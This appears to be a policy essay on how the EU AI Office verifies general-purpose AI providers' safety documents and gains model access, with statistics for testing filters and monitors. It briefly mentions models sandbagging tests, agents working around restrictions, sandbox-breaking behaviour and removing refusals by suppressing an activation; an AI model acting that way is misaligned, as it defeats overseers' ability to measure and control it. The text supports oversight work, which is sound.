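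Accounts differ on who received which questions. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands, one on safety and security and one mainly on copyright and transparency. Borak reports that more than 30 companies received questions across both strands. Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright questions only, and writes that some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. Euractiv's version fits better with Mätzler's account, in which providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. It also fits the expectation of the Code's drafters that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models. It remains unclear exactly how many companies received the safety questions.

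Those questions covered how the companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. They also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what the companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. These subjects suit a first letter because the answers are largely facts about an organisation, such as whether it has a contract with an evaluator. Virkkunen's list, as Euractiv reports it, did not include how often a model's refusals or filters fail, which would be much harder to establish by letter.

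The requests about copyright went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Many of these developers had published very little or nothing about their data.

A request did not mean that a company was under suspicion. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and Cornelißen reports that the letters went mainly to companies without such informal contact. But in October the Commission sent requests about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission sent them further questions in November.

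The AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. Both could help it check providers' documents. For example, an engineer who works on a filter may know that the provider's description of it is wrong.

### What a careful reader can catch

Some errors show up in the numbers alone. Suppose a provider reports a model with 200 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens of training text and 8 × 10^24 operations of training compute, which is just below the threshold for systemic risk. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token:

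6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

This estimate is more than twice the reported figure and well above the threshold of 10^25. The difference may have an innocent explanation, because some architectures use only part of their weights for each token. If this model uses 40% of them, the estimate falls to 7.2 × 10^24, which is close to what the provider reported. The description of the architecture, which Annex XI also requires, should show whether this is the case. If it does not, the AI Office can ask the provider what share of the weights the model uses for each token. The Commission can also specify how providers must measure and calculate such figures, which would make it harder to hide a discrepancy by using an unusual method.

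Safety documents also often lack the comparisons needed to interpret their results. A provider might report that novices with access to its model completed four of the ten steps in a harmless stand-in for a weapons task. This would be alarming if similar novices with only a search engine completed one step, and much less so if they also completed four.

A test can also be too small for the claim it is used to support. If testers make 50 attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds, the provider can truthfully report a success rate of zero. But for tests with no successes, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, or 6% here. Someone who can make hundreds of attempts would probably get through a filter that fails 6% of the time. This calculation also assumes that real attackers would use methods like the testers', and they may well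 have better ones.

Comparing documents can reveal further problems. The Model Report may describe tests of a version from March, while the release notes show that the company changed its filter in May. A Framework may require a safeguard at the tier the model has reached, but the Model Report may not mention it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison, collecting passages from AI companies' public documents that bear on each measure in a late draft of the Code's safety chapter. By doing the same with unredacted documents, the AI Office would quickly find which measures a company has not addressed, but not whether the company does what it has written.

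### What the reader has to take on trust

A Framework can be detailed and orderly even if none of the safeguards it describes exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the perspective of a fictional developer, basing it mainly on the Code. A real company has a model to protect, but a well-written Framework is not evidence that the company protects it.

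A provider might write in its Model Report that an activation probe checks every conversation and that the service blocks any request scoring above 0.5. An official can judge whether this design is reasonable and ask for the probe's test results. But the official cannot tell from the report whether the probe is running today, whether the threshold is still 0.5, whether the provider tested the weights that customers now use, or whether it left out a test because the result was bad.

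Raw records, such as logs of flagged requests, complete test transcripts and the dated history of a configuration file, are harder to fabricate than a written description because many details have to match across them. Requesting all the transcripts of a test also makes it harder for the provider to present only the good ones. But the provider still extracts the records from its own systems, and the AI Office may not know which records exist.

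The non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were among the signatories of an open letter to the European Council in November 2026. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, their main complaint about the current system was that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify such claims, for example on compute use and evaluation results. They also called on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

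The complaint is largely right, because the provider scores most of its own tests and writes up the results. The threat of a fine gives it a reason to be honest only to the extent that it expects to be caught. If a company thinks a false statement has a 2% chance of being discovered, a maximum fine of €600 million has an expected cost of €12 million, which may be less than the cost of delaying a release. Evaluation results seem the more serious of the letter's two examples. Officials can at least check a compute figure against the parameters, data and training time, whereas a test score depends on hundreds of small decisions by the people who ran the test.

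*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) discusses some of those decisions, focusing less on false statements than on judgements that look like technical necessities. One example comes from OpenAI's public documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When testers check whether a model can help with something dangerous, it sometimes refuses, and they cannot tell from the refusal whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is the cautious choice because it treats the model as capable.

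The way a provider scores refusals can determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures and 37.5% if the provider leaves them out. If the provider's higher risk tier begins at 40%, the model needs stronger safeguards only if refusals count as successes.

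In the same documentation, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company released the model anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. Whether that was acceptable depends on how much risk the company is willing to take, so better tests would not settle it.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such choices. Each provider would state what it decided at each point and on what principle. The Office would not prescribe the decisions, but it could compare them across companies and ask an outlier for its reasons. This would help with a weakness of the Code, which requires providers to justify their criteria but lets them decide how much to explain. The list would not stop a provider from answering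 dishonestly, so it can't replace the verification capacity that the open letter asks for. But the Office could start on it soon, since Martino Lena found all the examples in public documents.

Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for starting with documents, partly because the law sometimes requires it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the rule that the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance where the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office therefore has to request information before an ordinary compliance evaluation, though not before investigating systemic risks.

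Examining a model cannot reveal some facts, such as who approved its release, what the company knew at the time, and which documents a filter removed from the training data. Testers who know where a safeguard is and what threshold it uses can also target it directly, instead of spending weeks working out how the service is built.

A provider can also be held liable for an incorrect written answer. Suppose a company replies that its filter covers every way of reaching its model, and testers later find an unfiltered route for business customers. The Commission can then pursue the company for supplying incorrect information, which requires showing only that the statement was wrong and that the company was at least negligent in making it. Without the reply, the Commission would have to argue that the missing filter makes the risk unacceptable, which is difficult under a law that prescribes no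 particular safeguard.

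## How the AI Office gets access to a model

Documents can show that a provider has planned a safeguard, but checking whether it works requires examining the model. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for this purpose. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets the detailed rules and also covers how providers must answer requests for information. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

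### Grounds for an evaluation

*Article 92*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the law, gives two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. The AI Office may check any such model for compliance if its requests for information have proved insufficient. If a model has systemic risk, the office may also examine it to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without requesting information first. An alert from the scientific panel is a particular reason for such an investigation, but is not required. In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but does not need its consent.

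If a provider reports the error rate of its biology filter but cannot produce the test transcripts, the Commission could treat the information as insufficient and ask for access to the model to run its own tests of the filter. If the scientific panel warns that a new model classified as posing systemic risk can carry out cyberattacks, the Commission can examine that model even if the provider has fully answered every request for information.

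Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This could save both sides work, because examiners who know how a service is built can request access to the parts they need.

The Commission then requests access by a formal decision. The decision must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the technical means and conditions of access, the time limit, and the fines for failing to comply. The reasons limit what the Commission can plausibly demand. For example, if it wants to know how often a filter misses requests for help with cyberattacks, it would struggle to justify asking for all the code the company used to train the model.

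The provider must give access without undue delay and within the time limit. Otherwise it risks the same maximum fine as for a misleading answer to a request for information. It can ask for an extension or challenge the decision in the EU courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

### From replies to weights

Article 92 names only two kinds of access, application programming interfaces (APIs) and source code, but also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools". An API lets one program send requests to another, and many business customers already use models this way. Source code is the text of the programs that engineers wrote to train and run the model. It does not contain the model's weights, so the AI Office can't tell from the source code alone whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

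Even source code was once in dispute. Google lobbied the EU on a draft of the Act in 2021 and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this claim unsubstantiated. They distinguish several levels of access:

- black-box access, in which an examiner can only send requests and read the outputs
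- grey-box access, which adds limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities the model gives to possible next words
- white-box access, which covers the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model
- "outside-the-box" access, meaning background material such as code, training data and the results of internal tests

In January 2024, outside audits of leading commercial models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, gave auditors only black-box access and a little background material. Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation goes much further. The table matches the kinds of access Article 2 lists to these levels. The regulation does not define "internal access" or "system state", so those two rows are an interpretation.

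| Access listed in Article 2 | What an examiner could do with it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| API | Send requests and measure how often the safeguards fail | Black-box |
| Internal access | Use the staff's own tools, for example to switch off a filter or see the full chain of thought | Black-box or grey-box, depending on the tool |
| Source code | Check whether every route to the model passes through the filter | Outside-the-box |
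| Weights | Fine-tune the model and run it without the provider's filters | White-box |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which versions of the model and filter are running for customers | Mostly outside-the-box |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state | Read activations while the model handles a request, change them and observe the effect | Grey-box or white-box |

Black-box tests can show that a safeguard fails but reveal little about why one works. If a chatbot refuses a request, the examiner often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter intervened. The examiner can't try every possible request, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. METR warned that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had lacked information it needed to interpret the results.

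Some grey-box information makes tests much more efficient. Suppose a model gives a specific dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. An examiner who sends the request 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. But if the service returns the probability of each token, the examiner can calculate the 1 in 10,000 figure directly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in that reply. This works only for replies the examiner thinks of checking, and there are many ways to phrase dangerous instructions.

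An examiner can change the system state to find out what a refusal depends on. In the small network from the first section, with its first set of weights, the dangerous request produced an activation of 1 and a score of −1, so the network refused. If an examiner sets the activation to 0 during the calculation, the score rises to 1 and the network answers. The refusal therefore depends on that one activation, and anyone who can suppress it can remove the refusal.

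Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels for the external evaluators whom providers engage under the Code of Practice:

- Access Level 1 is black-box access with basic information. It already includes versions of the model without harmlessness training, the chain of thought, and the ability to switch off filters.
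- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' verdicts on individual requests.
- Access Level 3 adds full access to activations and to the filters themselves, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports.

Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies can provide Access Level 2 today. OpenAI and Anthropic have let British and American government institutes test several versions of their safeguards, and have told them about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues found that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. If the Commission used Article 2 in full, it would be attempting something largely new.

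### Objections to the breadth of access

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quotes the draft's most disputed phrase, which allowed "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Dutch business association AI & Partners objected that this standard would differ between providers, and wanted to limit access to what was "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

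CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, described the access as unlimited and the employee clause as a dangerous precedent. It wanted the Commission to request any model access only as a last resort, and then preferably through an API.

The Commission made some concessions to the critics. Under the final text, access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and each decision must set a time limit, which CCIA Europe had also requested. But the Commission kept the employee clause and made clear that access is not limited to what employees have. Otherwise, a company whose security rules stop all employees from copying the weights, or even reading them directly, could have given examiners just as little access.

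The final text does not rank APIs above other kinds of access, and using them in a fixed order would often waste time. Black-box tests are a sensible first step for measuring how often a filter fails. They can't show whether refusal training survives fine-tuning, so examiners testing that need fine-tuning access from the start.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the broad access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a civil society group, but asked for an explicit right to examine each model both with and without its safeguards. The AI Office could then see what the model could do for someone who gets around the safeguards, and how much risk remains when they are in place.

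The final regulation does not mention versions of a model without refusal training, but it requires providers to remove constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission could argue that refusals are such a constraint when it wants to measure a dangerous ability. A provider might reply that such a version is a different model, or that it never kept one. Access to the weights would largely solve this problem, because examiners could remove the refusals themselves by fine-tuning.

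### Speed, time and logs

The Commission's decision may set minimum technical requirements for the access, including latency (how quickly replies arrive) and throughput (how many requests the service can handle in a given time). These requirements can determine which tests are possible.

To show that a filter fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks, examiners need about 30,000 attacks without a single success, according to the rule of thumb from the previous section. If each attack is a conversation with 20 requests, the test takes 600,000 requests. This would take about six weeks at ten requests a minute, or ten hours at 1,000 a minute. A provider could therefore grant access and still make a serious test impractical by applying the rate limits it sets for small customers.

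The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation, although Uuk had asked for periods that reflect the model's complexity and risk. The Code asks signatories to give their external evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have often had less time. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. The Commission can avoid this by setting a longer period in its decision.

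Article 2 also allows the Commission to require a provider to switch off logs that would record the examiners' activity, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the examiners' requests might adjust its model or filter specifically for those requests. Casper and colleagues describe this weakness of black-box tests, where a developer can correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Uuk supported the rule for the same reason.

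CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop its proposed power to make providers disable logging. It argued that providers need logs to detect intruders and that Article 55 itself requires adequate cybersecurity. It suggested using controlled environments that would keep the logs but protect the confidentiality of the evaluation. The Commission kept the power with one small change. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft allowed the Commission to make providers "disable and remove" logging. The final text mentions only disabling it.

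CCIA Europe's objection is strongest when examiners work with the weights, because an unrecorded session would make them easier to steal. The Commission could address this by keeping its own record of the session, which the regulation does not prevent.

Switching off logs can also change the safeguards being examined. For example, a provider that closes accounts after repeated suspicious requests needs a record of those requests. Without that record, examiners would be testing a service with weaker safeguards than the one customers use.

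The provider knows about the evaluation because it has received the decision. It also knows which account or server the examiners are using, so it could give them a more cautious version of the model. To notice this, the examiners would have to compare the replies they get with those an ordinary customer gets.

### Weights outside the EU

Many of the leading providers are American, and their models' weights may never have been on a computer in the EU. Article 92 still applies to them, because the duty to give access falls on the provider wherever it keeps the model, so the difficulty of getting access is mainly practical.

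The simplest way would be for the provider to send the Commission a copy of the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But a stolen copy would run without the provider's filters, so the Commission would need to protect its copy about as well as the provider protects the original. It would also need enough specialised chips to run the model.

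Examiners can study a model remotely. In an arrangement that Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, examiners send their own programs to the provider's servers, where the programs can use the model's weights and activations but can't copy the weights. In one proposed version, examiners first develop the programs on a mock model they have full access to, and the provider then runs them on the real one.

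Remote access still carries some risk. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and some combinations of weights and activations may let an attacker reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else settles the dispute. The regulation contains no such procedure for individual tests. Examiners also have to trust that the provider is running the right model, since the provider controls the computer.

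Examiners could instead work in a secure room at the provider's offices, where they could use the weights more freely without taking them away. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as escorts for visitors, personnel screening, and temporary accounts that expire automatically. They also recommend recording which files a visitor opens, but this would be hard to combine with an order to switch off the logs.

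For most evaluations, giving examiners broad powers to work on the model remotely seems the best choice. It avoids making a second copy of the weights and lets examiners work from Brussels. A long investigation of a model's internal activity may justify sending them to the provider.

#### Trade secrets

Weights and source code are among a provider's most valuable secrets. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential. According to CCIA Europe, the article also limits requests to strictly necessary data and requires authorities to have adequate and effective cybersecurity. A provider could use the necessity rule to argue for narrower access. But Article 92 expressly allows access to source code, so secrecy alone can hardly justify a refusal.

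CCIA Europe complained that the draft ignored the cybersecurity duty in Article 78. The final regulation applies that duty to independent experts as well, and requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. It does not set specific security measures for the Commission's own computers, although the Code lists detailed ones for providers. The lack of specific measures matters most if the Commission wants its own copy of a model's weights.

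#### Entry to a provider's premises

Article 92 and the implementing regulation oblige a provider to grant the Commission access to a model, and the penalty for refusing is a fine. Neither gives the Commission power to enter the provider's premises to check the model. The AI Office's separate powers over AI systems do not change this, because they do not apply to the duties on models. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly allows the Commission to inspect the premises of very large online platforms.

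The Commission could still choose to evaluate a model at the provider's offices, since it sets the conditions of access and may ask for the same access that employees have. But if the provider refused to let officials in, they could not force entry. Even if the EU had a power of entry, it would be of little use against an unwilling company in California.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. The companies could agree to this voluntarily, but the Commission would need a new legal basis to require it.

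### Access by invitation in 2026

In spring 2026 the Commission could not yet compel access, so it depended on the cooperation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which responded very differently. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies, and the model's hacking abilities had alarmed governments. The British AI Security Institute was the only European authority that had been able to test it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without obtaining access, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided saying whether it had formally asked.

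In May, OpenAI volunteered to give the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a new model that can find and exploit security flaws, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, made the offer in writing. Regnier welcomed it, but the Commission had not decided who would use the model. The candidates included the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. When asked how the EU would keep access out of the wrong hands, Regnier promised only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions.

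Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed to members of the European Parliament on 6 May that the talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. Regnier said that from August the Commission would be able to ensure it got access "if needed".

ENISA gained access to a later model, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Regnier announced the access on 10 September and credited "constructive engagement" with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He said ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

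By then the Commission's powers had been in force for more than five weeks, and the prospect of a formal decision may have helped secure access. But the access went to ENISA, which does not enforce the rules on models. This kind of agreement also lets the company refuse a particular test, whereas under Article 92 the Commission decides what the examiners need.

No access decision under Article 92 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The only formal steps known so far are the requests for information that Mätzler describes. On 16 November, the AI Office also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, as Uuk reports in his newsletter. The Commission may have made an access decision confidentially, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires it to announce one. It did not adopt the Future of Life Institute's proposal to publish a summary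 of its findings after each evaluation, so it could examine a model without the public learning of it.

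## Testing safeguards by what the model does

Once examiners have access to a model, the most direct check is to send it requests and study the replies. The result depends on what kind of user they imitate, how hard they try to get past the safeguards and how they judge the replies, so a claim like "the model refused 99% of harmful requests" means little without those details.

The AI Office can borrow a procedure from the British AI Security Institute, a government research body that has tested safeguards at several companies. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The steps have no legal force in the EU and cover only misuse by people. The Code of Practice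 adds requirements for its signatories on how to carry out the tests.

### The harm and the misuser

Most providers forbid certain uses in their usage policies, but a test needs a claim that can turn out to be false. The Institute therefore suggests rewriting each ban as a requirement for the safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer should also state which misusers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes about them.

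The requirement for a chatbot's biology filter might be that someone with no laboratory training, an ordinary paid account and a month to spare cannot get usable instructions for producing a known pathogen. If the requirement also covered trained biologists, the testers would need more expertise. If it did not describe the misuser, the provider could try a few hundred crude requests and truthfully report an excellent result.

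In its second step, the Institute separates safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful output, those that keep dangerous users out, and those that keep the other two effective over time. The distinction matters when examiners choose what to test, because if they test a filter from an account the provider has already approved, they learn nothing about how well the provider screens its customers.

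In a loss-of-control scenario, the danger comes from the model itself, so testers may have no misuser to describe. They have to specify a situation instead, such as an AI agent that runs into a restriction halfway through a long task and can either stop or work around it.

### With and without the safeguard

A model that gives no dangerous instructions may have a good safeguard, or it may not know enough to be dangerous. Examiners can find out which by running the same tasks with the safeguards on and off. These are invented results for two models:

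| Model | Dangerous tasks completed, safeguards off | Dangerous tasks completed, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| B | 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Customers of both services see the same low figure, but A's safeguards prevented 57 of 60 successes, while B's prevented one of four, which could be chance. B is safe mainly because it is incapable, so this test gives almost no reason to trust the same safeguards on a much more capable successor.

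Anthropic already offers one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Examiners could compare the two without asking for a special version. But they would probably underestimate the effect of the safeguards, because Mythos still has some, although they are looser, and any refusal training in the shared weights affects both versions. For a full comparison, the Commission would have to use its right to have constraints removed.

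The examiners should also send harmless requests, because a safeguard that blocks everything gets a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

### How hard the testers try

Testing a safeguard harder can only make it look worse, so a provider that tests its own product has a reason to stop early. Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises, is meant to prevent this. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods of drawing out what a model can do, such as giving it more computing time, tools or fine-tuning. The methods must minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, and must match both the abilities of potential misusers and the way people are expected to use the model.

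The number of attempts can change a result considerably. Some published evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks use a measure called "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts would succeed at least once in five about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). A provider could correctly report either figure for the same model.

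A useful measure of safeguards is how long skilled testers need to defeat them. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system the Institute tested was still vulnerable in some way.

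A time like this is more informative than a pass or a fail because examiners can compare it with the resources of the misuser described in the requirement. Several hours of expert work would probably put off a curious teenager, but not a group with a month to work on it. Examiners should also report results at several levels of effort. If the testers were still finding new failures as often in the last week as in the first, they stopped too early to know how weak the safeguard is.

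### Grading the replies

Someone then has to decide which replies count as failures. A reply can sound helpful but contain instructions that would never work, or begin with a refusal and still reveal the important part. Judging this takes subject experts, but having them read tens of thousands of replies would be too slow and expensive, so testers often have another language model do most of the grading.

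Automated graders make mistakes too. The AI Security Institute built one to find cheating in its test transcripts, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. The Institute still treats the grader's counts as lower bounds, because it may miss some cases.

If experts have checked a sample, examiners can correct for such errors. Suppose a grader marks 30 of 1,000 replies as harmful. In the experts' sample it caught 80% of the harmful replies and wrongly marked 1% of the harmless ones. The estimated share of harmful replies is then

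(0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.025

or about 25 in 1,000. About 20 of the 30 marked replies were really harmful, and the grader missed another five. The AI Office should therefore ask for the grader's error rates whenever it asks for test results.

Examiners also have to check that the test itself works. The Institute once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that it was impossible to solve. A score of zero would have looked reassuring but shown nothing about the model's abilities.

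### What a thousand clean trials prove

The rule of thumb for tests without failures, three divided by the number of trials, comes from a short calculation. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np ≈ 3 and

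p ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard has no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A safeguard with that failure rate would still pass such a test about one time in 20, and would fail about 30,000 times in 10 million harmful requests. The real rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that it is. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%. If the grader missed a fifth of harmful replies, the bound for a test with no recorded failures would rise from 0.3% to almost 0.4%.

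The calculation assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the same kinds of requests the service will later receive. Test sets often violate this assumption. If a company writes 50 requests and produces 20 slight variations of each, it has 1,000 trials, but the variations of one request may nearly always succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test gives only as much information as 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is 6%.

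Deliberate misuse violates the assumption even more. People who misuse a model learn from each refusal, change their approach, and keep using whatever works. They may also tell others. Their later requests are then no longer random draws with a 0.3% chance of success, and nearly all of them may succeed until the provider notices. A safeguard could therefore pass 1,000 varied trials and still have a weakness that one patient person finds within a week and many others then use.

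The bound is still a reasonable guide to careless or one-off misuse, and it helps identify claims based on too few trials. For determined misusers, the AI Office needs to know how long skilled people who are free to adapt their approach take to find a weakness, and how quickly the provider repairs it.

### Comparing the result with the provider's threshold

The result must then be compared with a standard, which under the Code is largely the provider's own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose absence limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1.

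The company came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Among other things, it had teams work with the model for 16 hours on difficult scientific scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without it. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model. Their estimate for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

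The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below CB-2 but objects that nobody outside the company can tell which higher score would have put it above. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The AI Office can act on the first objection. A company that sees the score before deciding what counts as too high can always decide that the score is acceptable. The Code calls for measurable tiers, so the Office can ask a signatory which score would have changed its decision and whether it wrote that score down before the test.

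These thresholds concern what a model can do, but a provider also needs one for its safeguards, such as a failure rate of at most 0.5% against a particular kind of misuser. The examiners should compare this limit with the upper bound on the failure rate, not the observed rate. If testers see no failures in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3% and the safeguard meets the limit, but if they see none in 300 trials, the bound is 1% and it does not.

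A threshold for safeguards still needs a justification. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that leads from the results of safeguard tests to a decision on whether to release the model. A safety case would give the AI Office specific steps to dispute, such as an estimate of how many people would try to misuse the model. It also needs updating as people find new ways to defeat safeguards, so the Institute recommends regular reassessment. Signatories of the Code also recognise the importance of continuously assessing how effective their safeguards are.

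### Why most alarms are false

Monitors and filters need a second kind of calculation, because they can fail by blocking harmless requests as well as by missing harmful ones. Take a monitor that catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Both figures sound good. Now suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and the service receives 10 million requests:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
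|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Only 95 of about 10,095 flags (0.94%) are correct. The monitor is working, but harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are harmful requests.

A laboratory test can hide this. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same monitor would flag 950 of the harmful requests and one of the harmless ones, so 99.9% of its flags would be correct. If a provider reports this percentage without the make-up of the test set, the AI Office can learn almost nothing from it about the provider's live service.

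Whether the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its June launch announcement, that it had set Fable's safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A flagged user is switched to a less capable model, which is a tolerable inconvenience. Closing an account or calling the police after every flag would be indefensible if 99 of 100 flags were wrong.

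A second check can help, as in the cascades that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms in the example and keeps 95% of the correct flags, about 100 false alarms and 90 correct flags remain, so nearly half of the flags are correct. But the whole system then catches 90% of harmful requests instead of 95%.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of how many harmful requests a monitor catches. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. This is possible, since nearly all of the missing blocks may have been false alarms. But in the example above, a monitor that stopped catching any harmful requests would produce only 1% fewer flags. To check Anthropic's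 claim, the AI Office would need to test the safeguards with requests already known to be harmful.

It could not get the answer by reading unflagged traffic either. The five missed requests are among almost 10 million others, so a reader would have to read about 2 million requests to find one.

### Models that recognise tests

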